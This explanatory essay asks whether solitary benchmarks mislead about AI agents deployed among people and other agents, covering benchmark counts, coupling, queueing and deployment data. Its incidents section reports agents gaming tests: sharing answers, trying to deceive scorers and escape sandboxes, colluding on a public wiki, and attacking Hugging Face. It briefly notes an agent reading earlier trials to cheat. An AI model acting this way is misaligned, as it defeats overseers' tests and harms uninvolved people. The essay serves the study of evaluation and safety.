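# Evaluating AI agents in crowded and sparse environments

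## What counts as a crowded environment

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, acting through software tools or a body. Examples include coding agents, which edit files and run tests, and driverless cars. Developers evaluate agents by giving them tasks and scoring the results. The test setting can be sparse, with nobody else around, or crowded, with people and other agents at work in the same codebase, calendar, market or street. Several research groups argued in 2025 and 2026 that testers rely too heavily on sparse settings. Their argument depends on what "crowded" means, and a large number of agents is a poor definition.

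### Agents and how testers score them

The agents that companies now deploy for programming and office work run on large language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to continue the text they receive. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe such an agent as a loop. The model plans its next step, acts on its environment with the tools it has, observes the outcome, and plans again. Software around the model keeps the loop going. The *harness* turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text, and the *scaffold* gives the model access to tools, files and memory. A chatbot that answers once and stops is not an agent in this sense because it has no loop.

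An agent's work is harder to grade than a quiz answer because the agent changes its surroundings. According to *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), an evaluator has to judge whether the system chose useful intermediate steps, used its tools correctly, recovered from errors, respected constraints and reached an end state that an outsider can check. Much of the working vocabulary appears in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A *task* is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. A *trial*, or *episode*, is one attempt at a task, run in full from a starting state to a scored end state. A *grader* is the logic that scores some aspect of the run, and can be code, another language model or a person. The *evaluation harness*, which is separate from the agent's own harness, provides instructions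 and tools, runs the tasks, records the steps and adds up the grades. Graders look at the end state because an agent's own account of it can be wrong. For example, a flight-booking agent can report a successful booking when the airline's database holds no reservation.

Language models vary from one run to the next, so testers repeat each task. If an agent succeeds in 75% of its episodes, the chance that it succeeds three times out of three is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance of at least one success in three is about 98%. These calculations assume that the episodes are independent. Testers can easily make them independent by starting each one from a fresh copy of the environment that nobody else can access. This is good practice, but it makes private environments the default, so a tester who wants other people or agents in the environment has to add them.

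Some tests include a *simulated user*, a program that plays a person. In τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, which cover settings such as retail support and airline booking, a second language model plays the customer. One customer is hardly a crowd, so the term *solitary test* covers any test in which no other party acts on the environment while the agent works, except at most one simulated user. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the environments in which researchers train and test agents, draws the line differently. It lists τ-bench as single-agent and τ²-bench as multi-agent.

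### Four parts of crowding

Crowding is the degree to which other parties' actions change what an agent can or should do. Four factors increase it. *Agent count* is the number of agents present, whether or not they affect one another. *Density* is the number of parties per unit of shared space, time or resource, such as people per square metre for a robot or requests per second for a server. *Coupling* is how much one agent's result depends on what the others do. *Contention* occurs when total demand for a shared resource exceeds its supply.

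Whether an environment counts as crowded depends mostly on coupling, the degree to which agents' actions affect one another. Reid and colleagues use coupling to distinguish a multi-agent system from several agents that happen to run at once, and the formal definitions in the survey by Li and colleagues make this distinction precise. When a single agent acts, the probability of the next state s′ depends on the present state s and the agent's action a: P(s′ | s, a). With N agents, a becomes the list of all their actions, (a₁, …, a_N), and agent i receives a reward R_i(s, a₁, …, a_N) that may depend on the whole list. If each agent has ten actions to choose from, four agents can produce 10,000 combinations in a single step. But if each agent's reward, and the part of the world it deals with, respond only to its own action, the problem splits into N separate problems, and adding agents changes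 nothing for any of them.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) illustrates contention with a scenario in which four researchers, each with an agent, have 92 jobs to run overnight on one cluster. The jobs need 288 million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text that providers count to measure language model use). The shared budget is 100 million, with a cap of 400,000 a minute, so demand is nearly three times supply. At the capped rate, the whole budget could be used up in 250 minutes, and an agent that starts early and uses tokens freely can leave none for a colleague's more important job. Contention usually leads to coupling in this way, but a manager could prevent this by giving each researcher a fixed 25 million tokens. Total demand would still exceed supply, but no agent could take anything from another.

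Coupling can also arise where nothing is scarce. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two experiments that differ mainly in how much the agents' work depended on each other's. In one, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, but if one agent missed a flaw, the others' work did not suffer. In the other, each swarm of up to 80 agents built a computer game. Every agent in both experiments had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), so they did not compete for hardware. But the parts of a large program come to depend on each other, and so do the agents who write them.

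Density can also rise by itself. A documentation site that answers 500 agents' requests every second is dense, but if it can answer 5,000 and the agents only read, no agent's visit affects another's.

### Hard cases

A thousand agents are not crowded if each runs in its own sealed sandbox, with an isolated copy of the environment, because none of them can affect the others. Evaluation harnesses that run tasks concurrently routinely create roughly this arrangement, and nobody would call the result a multi-agent test. If the agents all draw on one rate-limited service, however, a burst of requests from some of them slows the rest, so they are slightly coupled. A thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake, but that doesn't make them coupled, since no copy makes the mistake because of another. By contrast, three agents instructed to rewrite the same server in three different programming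 languages are very crowded.

People alone can change what an agent should do, so a tester who counted only agents would wrongly classify a chat channel with one assistant and sixteen people as solitary. *When Should AI Chime In* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 35 live typed conversations among groups of two to four people. The participants then wrote factual messages that an AI could usefully have contributed, and marked when each one should have appeared. The right time depends on what the group is doing. For example, a note about hotel prices distracts people who haven't started discussing lodging, and comes too late for people who have already picked a hotel. Language models chose a turn that some participant considered ideal 57.8% of the time when they could read the whole conversation first, but only 19.0% of the time when they had to decide live, one turn at a time. Outsiders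 who tried the live version managed only 23.7%, so a good part of the difficulty would face any newcomer to the group.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests a setting more like the sixteen-person channel. An assistant schedules a meeting for between 2 and 20 simulated users, and it succeeds less often as the group grows. The decline could come from having more people in the conversation or more calendars to reconcile. A second comparison separates the two by keeping the same participants and constraints but having a single organiser do all the talking. With the same calendars to reconcile, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points for each of the four models tested. Some of the gain may come from the organiser's tidier answers, because the scores also vary considerably with the model that plays the users.

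People who never post add little crowding unless their presence changes what the assistant should write. For example, if the assistant holds salary data that only the HR director may see, it should not post that data in a channel that an engineer has joined.

### Teams, rival errands and strangers

Crowds also differ in what the other parties want. In a *team with a shared goal*, such as the swarms that built games, every agent works toward one result, and the difficulty is dividing the work and fitting the pieces together. *Agents that serve different users*, such as the four researchers' agents or patients' agents competing for appointments at one clinic, have no built-in common goal. Each can act sensibly for its own user while the group does badly. In a *population of strangers*, such as the agents in a marketplace or on the open web, there is no common employer and perhaps no common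 rules.

How the agents are related affects what a tester can score. A team produces one product, which the tester can grade. If the agents serve different users, the tester needs a *group outcome*, a score for the combined result for all parties, and probably also a measure of how evenly the benefits are shared. If the agents are strangers, it may be unclear whose benefit the score should include.

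Reid and colleagues sort deployments similarly, but by who governs them. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. In open environments, there is no central authority. The two schemes mostly group deployments the same way, but they differ on cases like the overnight token budget, where a single employer may control all the agents even though they serve different people.

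The natural control for this kind of crowd is a *coordinator*, a single agent that serves every user. Paliskara and colleagues compare it with a *peer-to-peer team*, in which each user has an agent and the agents can message one another, and with a *silent team*, which is the same but without messages. Where it makes sense, they add a solo run with one user, one agent and no competition for the resource. The token-budget scenarios have groups of 4, 8 or 16 users.

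### Pairs and queues

There is some reason to expect crowding to grow faster than the number of parties, because n parties can form n(n−1)/2 pairs. Four parties can form 6 pairs, 16 can form 120, and 80 can form 3,160. These figures are upper limits on how many pairs actually deal with each other. The 45 agents that looked for security flaws could form 990 pairs, but few of those pairs mattered much to anyone's result. Organisation also lowers the number, because a coordinator with 16 users has only 16 lines of communication to maintain, while 16 peers could have 120.

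Waiting time follows a different rule, rising much faster than traffic as a server nears full load. In the simplest model of a queue, one server handles jobs that arrive at random and take random amounts of time, and the line has no maximum length. If u is the server's utilisation, the share of time it is busy, the average time from a job's arrival to its completion is the average service time multiplied by 1/(1−u). A machine that averages ten minutes to test a code change will return the result after an average of 20 minutes at 50% load and 100 minutes at 90%, so 1.8 times the traffic makes the wait five times as long. At 99% load the average is 1,000 minutes, nearly 17 hours, and at 100% the line grows without limit.

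These delays begin before contention does, because at 90% load the machine's capacity still exceeds average demand. An agent that has the machine to itself will never experience them. The formula also assumes that arrivals don't depend on the length of the line. Agents that resubmit a job whenever an answer is slow would violate that assumption and lengthen everyone's wait.

### The argument for crowded testing

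The case for crowded testing usually appears in pieces. *Agent Island* (2026), which presents a game for AI agents modelled on the television show *Survivor*, holds that static test environments do not adequately capture cooperation and conflict between agents. *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence* (2025) argues that more and bigger single-agent tasks do not reliably produce the abilities that agents need among other agents. Assembled, the argument has four premises:

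1. Evaluations of AI agents are mostly solitary.
2. The environments in which people deploy agents are crowded.
3. Crowding changes how agents perform.
4. Scores from solitary tests do not predict that change.

Therefore, solitary evaluations mislead about how agents will perform in deployment.

Premise 1 can be checked by counting. It would be false if a large share of the benchmarks developers rely on, or of the private tests they run before a release, included other active parties in the environment. The count has to be weighted, because a hundred obscure multiplayer games would not offset a handful of solitary benchmarks that every developer reports.

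Deployment records would refute premise 2 if they showed that agents mostly work for one person, in a private copy of the files, and hand over a result before anyone else touches the material. Industry representatives told Reid and colleagues in mid-2026 that organisations rarely design agents to coordinate. That does not refute the premise, because agents working for different people in one organisation may still interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Anthropic expects real-world interactions between agents to increase soon, but a forecast cannot establish premise 2, which is about the present.

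Testing premise 3 requires comparing the same model on the same tasks, alone and alongside other agents. If performance were the same, the premise would fail. Raw scores are misleading, though, because contention lowers the best achievable score. No arrangement of agents can finish 288 million tokens' worth of jobs on a budget of 100 million. Paliskara and colleagues therefore divide the value of the completed jobs by the value of the best feasible plan. If groups kept the same fraction of that optimum as they grew, this would count against the premise, no matter how many jobs went unfinished. Better performance in a crowd would not count against it, because the premise covers change in either direction.

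Premise 4 could be false even if crowding greatly reduced performance. Suppose model A scores 90 alone and model B scores 80, and every model loses 30% of its score in a crowd. A then gets 63 and B gets 56. A buyer who had seen only the solitary scores would still choose the better model, and could calculate the crowded scores once someone published the percentage loss. If A instead fell to 50 and B to 70, a buyer relying on the solitary scores would choose the model that does worse in a crowd. Evidence against the premise would therefore be a close relation between solitary and crowded scores across many models and several levels of crowding. For someone choosing between models, a stable ranking would be enough to refute it. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release would also need to know the size of the drop and have grounds to think that the crowd will not produce an *emergent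 failure*, a bad group outcome that testing the agents one at a time cannot reveal.

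## Whether agent evaluations are mostly solitary

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method, and developers usually publish a new model's scores on a dozen or so of them. Checking premise 1 mostly means finding out, for each benchmark, who else acts during an episode and whether they share what the agent is working on.

### Inside eleven benchmarks

Most of the entries below follow descriptions in the survey by Li and colleagues and in the evaluation guide from Anthropic.

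| Benchmark | What the agent works on | Others who act during an episode | Do they share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | A copy of a code repository with a reported problem | None | No |
| SWE-Bench Pro | The same, with harder problems | None | No |
| Terminal-Bench | A containerised computer with a command line | None | No |
| OSWorld | A desktop operating system | None | No |
| WebArena | Working copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites | None | No |
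| MLE-bench | Data and code for machine learning contests | None | No |
| BrowseComp | The open web | Strangers who run and edit the sites | Yes, but the agent only reads |
| τ-bench | A company's customer records | One simulated customer | No, the customer only talks |
| τ²-bench | Company records and the customer's own account or device | One simulated customer, with tools | Yes, both can change it |
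| Vending-Bench | A simulated vending-machine business | Simulated suppliers and shoppers | No rival seller |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Vending machines at one location | Rival agents, each with a machine | Yes, they compete for shoppers |

The first nine evaluations are solitary or nearly so. Vending-Bench is harder to classify because the agent deals with several simulated parties, but they are part of the environment and don't compete with it. Only the Arena version has other agents pursuing the same customers.

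In SWE-bench Verified, the agent receives a problem report from a real Python project and edits a private copy of the code. Its solution passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and no existing test breaks. The repository stays frozen while the agent works, so the agent never has to deal with other people's changes. In a live project, a colleague might merge a change to the same function before the agent finishes, and a correct fix would then conflict with the new code. MLE-bench includes other competitors in a sense, because the agent's score is compared with those of people who entered the original contest, but that contest is over, so they can't respond to what the agent does.

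BrowseComp is a less clear case. The agent searches for obscure facts on the real internet, which millions of people use and edit. But the agent publishes nothing and other readers rarely slow it down, so the agent and other people barely affect each other, and the test is solitary in practice.

### What developers report at release

Some of these benchmarks are now dated. According to Anthropic's guide, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to over 80% in one year, so developers have moved to harder tests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, lists 14 benchmarks, including two coding tests (FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2), a science version of Terminal-Bench, and OSWorld 2.1, on which the model scored 89.3%. The page also gives scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ten of the 14 and for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on seven,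 so the list is a fair guide to how buyers compare the leading models. None of the 14 is labelled multi-agent or multi-user.

The same page describes Fable 5.2 as able to coordinate "hundreds or even more than a thousand subagents". A *subagent* is an agent that a lead agent starts, instructs and waits for. Anthropic bases this claim on its own testing, and the benchmark table has no score for it.

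Developers do report scores for subagents elsewhere. Natural20's newsletter *mythos 5 just got released* relays a result from the system card for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. (A *system card* is a developer's report on a model's capabilities and safety tests.) On BrowseComp, a version with subagents working in parallel reached 93.3%, more than any version with a single agent. That version is a multi-agent system, but its environment is as empty as before because the subagents all belong to the system under test and share one employer and one question.

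Working with subagents may be the easy kind of teamwork. In its research on swarms, Anthropic found that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, sending a prompt and getting back a result. They struggle when the others are long-lived peers with their own goals and nobody is clearly in charge. A high score with subagents is therefore weak evidence that an agent will work well with peers.

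The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written in summer 2026, reports the broadest check of system cards. It found one multi-agent evaluation, Vending-Bench Arena, apart from some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic lists "multi-agent orchestration" with agentic search in that card, which suggests more tests of a lead agent and its helpers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes Vending-Bench itself, which has no rival agents.

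The Foundation's count predates several important cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced those models on November 9. The count also excludes Google's Gemini 4 and OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra. At least one newer card, the one for Fable 5.2, may be an exception. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of that card by Mowshowitz (2026), discusses part of its alignment chapter under the heading "The Anti-Swarm", so Anthropic has probably begun to include swarm behaviour in its safety assessments. A heading is weak evidence, though, and this one doesn't show the size or type of the crowd.

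Anthropic's largest published experiments with crowds, the swarms of up to 80 agents, appeared as separate research in August 2026. A separate study need not be repeated for each new model, and a buyer can't learn from a study of earlier models whether Fable 5.2 works better among other agents than Fable 5.1 did.

### What the surveys count

Li and colleagues describe existing environments as mostly single-agent and call for more that involve cooperation and competition. They don't publish a total, but their tables mark each environment as single- or multi-agent, and the marks add up as follows:

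| Domain | Environments | Marked multi-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical interfaces | 22 | 0 |
| Deep research | 24 | 0 |
| Code | 20 | 0 |
| Tool use | 18 | 1 |
| Robots and virtual bodies | 18 | 3 |
| Games | 33 | 14 |
| Specialist fields | 27 | 1 |
| Cross-domain | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 178 | 19 |

About 11% of the evaluations are multi-agent. Outside games, only 5 of 145 (3.4%) are. One of those five is τ²-bench, which qualifies only because its simulated customer can also use tools. None of the 66 evaluations in graphical interfaces, deep research and code are multi-agent, and these are the three domains closest to what companies sell as office and coding agents.

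These figures are rough. The survey's list is selective, and some entries, such as the exam-style Humanity's Last Exam, hardly have an environment. Scenario Dreamer, a driving simulator, counts as single-agent even though it simulates the surrounding traffic. The survey's tables also omit MultiAgentBench and three multi-agent environments that its text discusses (Generative Agents, Collab-Overcooked and WhodunitBench). Adding these four would raise the multi-agent share to 23 of 182, or 12.6%, so it would take a much larger error to overturn the conclusion.

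A smaller count gives a similar result. In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7*, Meiklejohn (2026) examined nine benchmarks cited in papers on multi-agent systems and found that two, TravelPlanner and Silo-Bench, were designed with multi-agent evaluation in mind. TravelPlanner may not belong in that count. Its task is to plan an itinerary that satisfies many constraints, which either a team or a single agent can do, and Li and colleagues mark it as single-agent.

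Meiklejohn's main complaint is that researchers run teams of agents on tests designed for a single agent. The score then shows whether the answer was right, but not how many messages the team wasted, how much work two agents duplicated, or what happened when one got stuck. A paper with "multi-agent" in its title may therefore use only tests designed for a single agent.

### Why testers isolate agents

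Testers have good reasons to test agents alone, and the most basic is that each trial should start from a clean state. Anthropic recommends isolating every trial because files and cached data left over from one can make an agent fail the next for reasons unrelated to its ability, or help it cheat. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the project history from earlier trials.

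Shared conditions also make scores less certain than they look. Suppose an agent succeeds in 75% of 100 independent trials. The standard error, a measure of how far chance is likely to move the result, is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or about 4.3 percentage points. But suppose the trials run in batches of ten on the same machine, and a full disk or a slow network tends to affect a whole batch. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in a batch and ρ is the correlation between two trials in the same batch. With ρ = 0.2, this factor is 2.8 and the standard error rises to about 7.2 points, the same as for about 36 independent trials.

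Reproducibility is a related concern, because a tester who reruns a benchmark six months later wants any change in the score to come from the model. On the live web, pages disappear and correct answers go out of date. Human participants are even harder to keep constant, since they learn, get bored and can't return to their starting state.

When several agents work together, it is also hard to decide which one is at fault for a failure. Suppose four agents write a program. One renames a function, another keeps calling it by the old name, and the program crashes. Either could have prevented this, and so could a third agent that reviewed the code and missed the error. Each additional agent adds another possible cause of failure, and finding the cause is difficult even with one agent. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. A researcher at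 Anthropic then noticed that the grader rejected correct answers over rounding and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. With these problems fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the score was 95%, so more than half the apparent failures had come from the test setup.

Costs rise quickly too. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2. If an agent writes 500,000 tokens in an episode, 100 solitary episodes cost $2,000 in output alone. With 16 such agents in each episode, the bill is $32,000, and the tester still has only 100 independent group outcomes. An agent's result may also depend on which models fill the other seats, and testing different combinations multiplies the cost again. Five models can fill a two-seat test in 15 ways and a four-seat test in 70, if the seats are interchangeable. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan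 and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 workshop whose participants warned that the cost of evaluating agents limits who can do it. They also listed the evaluation of agents within networks of other agents as a topic that still needed research.

These reasons don't all support solitary testing equally well. A clean start requires that nothing carry over from one episode to the next, but several agents can still meet within an episode. A tester can reset a shared codebase, a calendar and all 16 agents as easily as one agent's files, at least if the other parties are software. Results can also still be reproducible in the statistical sense that repeated runs give similar averages. The main obstacles are attribution and cost, and both are less serious if the tester wants only a group outcome and can use cheap models as the other agents.

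Isolation can also remove conditions whose effects a user needs to know about. Anthropic's guide treats limited memory on a machine as noise to eliminate, which is right for measuring how well a model writes code. But when twenty agents share a company's test server, handling memory shortages is part of their task. The guide itself recommends that the agent under test work roughly as it does in production, and that teams add monitoring and user studies because automated tests can give false confidence when they don't match real use.

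### The multi-agent benchmarks that do exist

The obvious objection to premise 1 is that researchers have built many multi-agent tests. *MultiAgentBench* (2025), by Kunlun Zhu, Hongyi Du and colleagues, is among the best known. It has language-model agents write research proposals, build structures in the game Minecraft, diagnose database faults and write software together. Two further scenarios, bargaining and the hidden-role game Werewolf, involve competition. *MultiAgentBench* also varies which agents can talk to each other. In a *star*, one agent directs the rest. In a *chain*, each agent passes work to the next. A *tree* has layers of managers, and in a *graph*, agents communicate with one another directly. The graph performed best in the research scenario.

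Besides scoring the finished product, it uses a language model to detect milestones and record which agents contributed to each. If there are M milestones and an agent contributed to n of them, that agent's score is n/M, and the team's score is the average over its members. This gives a tester some information about who contributed, but the team's score can rise just because more members work on each milestone. If one member of a four-agent team reaches all ten milestones alone, the team scores 0.25. If two members work on every milestone together, it scores 0.5, although the second member may have only added to the cost of the run. The benchmark therefore reports task scores separately.

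MultiAgentBench tests agents in groups, so agent evaluations are not all solitary. Most of its scenarios give a few agents a shared goal, which is also the most common multi-agent design outside games. Collab-Overcooked has agents with different ingredients and information prepare meals together, and RoboFactory has several robot arms handle objects jointly. Silo-Bench divides a problem among several agents, and CooperBench has coding agents work side by side.

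Most evaluations that put agents in conflict are games. GTBench and PokéLLMon essentially use two-player contests, and AvalonBench uses a hidden-role board game for five to ten players. Players in these games are very strongly coupled, since one player's lie can decide the result for everyone. But the number of players is fixed, every player knows it is in a game, and none is doing a task for an outside user. Playing Avalon well shows some skill at deceiving others and detecting deception, which is only a small part of what an agent needs when it shares a calendar with forty colleagues.

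Larger or more mixed crowds are uncommon. Generative Agents simulated a village of 25 characters, mainly to see whether believable social behaviour would emerge, so it offers no task score that a buyer could use. The driving simulator MetaDrive can put dozens of vehicles on the same road, and Melting Pot, a suite of multiplayer games, predates agents built on language models. The main examples with agents that serve different people are recent and fairly small, such as the scenarios with up to 16 users in *Worse Together*.

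Developers rarely report these tests, which weakens the objection. Apart from τ²-bench and Vending-Bench Arena, the multi-agent benchmarks named here appear mainly in research papers, and the comparisons published with new models still consist almost entirely of solitary tests. Premise 1 is therefore well supported for public evaluations. Developers' private tests are harder to judge. Anthropic's remark about a thousand subagents shows that some private tests involve many agents, though in that case all the subagents work under the same lead agent.

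## How many people and agents deployed agents meet

Premise 2 is that people deploy agents in crowded environments. Some measurements relevant to it show *exposure*, meaning that other agents or people are present, and others show *coupling*, meaning that their presence changes what happens. For example, two agents that read the same web page are exposed to each other, but they are coupled if they both rewrite it. Most published figures measure exposure, because counting who is present is much easier than finding out what would have happened without them.

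### Code on GitHub

The best data come from GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Coding agents submit *pull requests* there, which are proposed changes for someone to review and merge into the project. Many agents leave an identifying mark. Amplifying (2026) found one on 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests, sampled in December 2026. Amplifying's *Languages*, a tracker that covers 32 programming languages, puts the share at 30.1%, up from 19.4% about a month earlier. The tracker's count of marked pull requests also rose from 3.4 million to 9 million over that month, so the rise is probably due more to wider coverage than to a sudden increase in agents' work. The true share may be higher than either estimate, because some agents work under the developer's own name and leave no public trace.

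Claw Times (2026) cites a count by the news site The Information of 17 million agent pull requests in March 2026, up from roughly 4 million in September 2025. GitHub's chief operating officer also reported 275 million commits (saved changes) a week in 2026, including people's work, compared with 1 billion in all of 2025. GitHub projects a total of 14 billion commits for 2026. AI World suggests that agents could write more pull requests than people within a year, though it calls this projection seemingly unrealistic.

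All of these figures are only loose measures of exposure. A project can receive fifty pull requests from agents in a year without having two open at once. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, checked for overlap in a dataset of 33,596 agent pull requests from 2,807 repositories (a repository holds one project's code). They found that 79.4% of the pull requests were open at the same time as another agent pull request. There were 580,913 overlapping pairs, so each pull request with any overlap had an average of about 44 others open beside it. A few very busy projects probably account for much of that average, since only 40.2% of the repositories had any overlap. An open pull request may also be finished work waiting for a reviewer, so overlap doesn't mean that two agents were working at the same moment.

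Xu and colleagues measured coupling by taking one overlapping pair of changes from each of 747 repositories and trying to merge them. They could test 716 of the pairs. Two changes conflict when version-control software can't combine them without help. This happened in 19.8% of pairs from the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex, and 41.7% of pairs from different products. In over a quarter of the reported conflicts, one change edited a file that the other deleted. The gap may not be due to the products, because projects that use several of them may also have more people involved or more work under way.

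A conflict can do little harm, for example if a developer asked for two versions of a feature and always meant to discard one. But merging text catches only the most obvious problems. If one agent adds a required input to a function and another writes a new call without it, the two changes can merge cleanly and still break the program.

Agents' changes can also conflict with changes made by people. Ogenrwot and Businge's *AgenticFlict* (2026) tested agents' pull requests against the main version of each project and found conflicts in 27.67% of them. A conflict arises only if another change was merged after the agent copied the project, so the figure measures coupling with people and agents combined. SWE-bench Verified freezes the repository, so these conflicts cannot occur there.

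### Web traffic

Automated programs now make more web requests than people do. In the week to June 5, 2026, bots sent 57.4% of the web page requests handled by Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites (PPC Land). The security company Thales put the automated share at 53% for 2025 (Help Net Security, *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic*). Cloudflare's figure covers only requests for HTML pages, while Thales's also includes traffic from apps and other software (Digital Applied, 2026).

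Very little of this traffic comes from agents as defined here. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reports that 68% of the AI-driven traffic that the firm HUMAN Security observed in 2025 came from *crawlers*, which copy page after page to collect training data. Scrapers that collect data for immediate use made up about 32%, and agents that carry out tasks in a browser made up only 1.7%. Some scrapers may be fetching pages for an agent, so 1.7% could be too low. A July article in Fortune (2026) reported that traffic from task-performing agents had grown by 7,851% in a year, or nearly 80-fold. Since HUMAN Security found that AI-driven traffic as a whole nearly tripled, this implies that these agents started from a share of about 0.06%.

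Traffic shares measure exposure, and a site can serve a crawler and a reader without either affecting the other unless it runs short of capacity. Under the simple queueing model described earlier, if ordinary readers keep a small site's server busy 40% of the time and a crawler raises this to 90%, the average response time for everyone becomes six times as long. A large site could handle the same number of requests without a noticeable delay.

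Agents, like crawlers, can impose this kind of load. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) describes an October 5, 2026 report by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The foundation found that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. At Vanderbilt University, agents requested a single news address tens of thousands of times, according to a September article in Fortune (2026). The Wikimedia case is evidence of coupling because the foundation had to deal with the load. The Vanderbilt count shows heavy exposure but doesn't show whether any other reader had to wait.

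### Offices and shared products

There is less evidence about office agents. Reid and colleagues give no figure for how often one person's agent encounters another's in a shared document or calendar. These encounters can easily lead to coupling. For example, if two colleagues' agents both see a free hour on a third colleague's calendar, only one can book it. Agents placing a group food order with a spending limit are also coupled, since each agent's choice leaves less money for the rest.

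Customer-service systems sometimes contain several agents, but these interact very little. Typically, one agent routes a query to a specialist and passes on the full context, and often only one agent is active at a time. Reid and colleagues also report that consumers' own agents are starting to use these services. Two agents with different owners and possibly opposed goals then meet, but again there is no count of these encounters.

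### Groups of agents that acted outside their tests

In several incidents in 2026, agents that developers were testing or training made contact with each other and affected outsiders. One took place on DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language programming wiki that anyone could edit. In May and June, OpenAI's agents used it as a message board to share test answers and ways to avoid restrictions. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports more than 15,000 edits by agents. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that the agents posted under 3,700 names they chose for themselves. An agent can use more than one name, so the number of agents is uncertain, but Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) cites a Reuters report that puts it in the thousands.

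*Agents coordinating without being told to*, by noze, reports that the agents' task included no instruction to collaborate. When the wiki's volunteer moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent told the others where to find a replacement. According to *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026), the wider public learned of this only after independent researchers went looking for unauthorised AI activity in late August. After Reuters reported the incident, OpenAI confirmed it and described it as misalignment, a failure of an AI system to follow human intentions. Volunteers then found more sites that the agents had used, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher.

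A larger and better documented incident took place in July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Around 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

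Many of the agents had tasks that faults in the benchmark made impossible, and they worked together on ways to deceive the scoring software. The investigators concluded that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some of the group's experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task so that others could learn from the result. One agent became a central organiser and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. But the group did not find a general way to fool the scorer during the period under review, and METR could not determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Agents sometimes overwrote each other's work, and one gave its peers only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan.

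It is less clear whether the group also changed what its members were willing to do. Of 533 agents that were on the message board well before the attack began, over 90% joined in, which could reflect peer pressure. But when the investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 participants, 97 showed an interest in learning about the scorer and only 21 in helping their peers or the collective. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. They also spent only six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered.

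The Cooperative AI Foundation cautions that the message board's members may have been unusually receptive to peer pressure, because an agent was unlikely to discover the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The Foundation still concludes that the group probably made individual agents' failures worse, since some agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so. More generally, it argues that safety often fails to carry over from single agents to groups.

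It also warns that many agents may fail at once. Bad behaviour can spread from agent to agent (coupling), or something in a shared environment, such as a file they all read, can trigger the same failure in each agent separately. The second kind of failure needs no contact between agents but could do just as much damage.

Anthropic was affected as well as OpenAI. The Foundation cites the UK AI Security Institute, which reported that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories during cybersecurity tests to coordinate with agents from other test runs.

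These incidents show that agents can affect one another through shared services, even when their developer intends each to work alone. The incidents also affected people who had no part in the tests, such as the wiki's moderators. They don't show how crowded ordinary deployment is, because the agents were not working for customers.

### One person with one agent

One objection, which has good support, is that most deployed agents work for one person, or under a lead agent that gives them separate pieces of a job. Reid and colleagues report that organisations rarely design agents to coordinate, and that coding products which run several agents generally have one agent delegate to the rest. However, their evidence comes from a small group, as they thank only ten people for advice on industry practice.

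Larger samples of code also suggest that agents usually work with few people and rarely meet agents from other products. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports that researchers at Rochester Institute of Technology examined 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025 and found that a single developer usually reviewed the agent's work. Xu and colleagues found that only 0.5% of overlapping pairs came from two different products, and that these pairs appeared in 122 of the 2,807 repositories.

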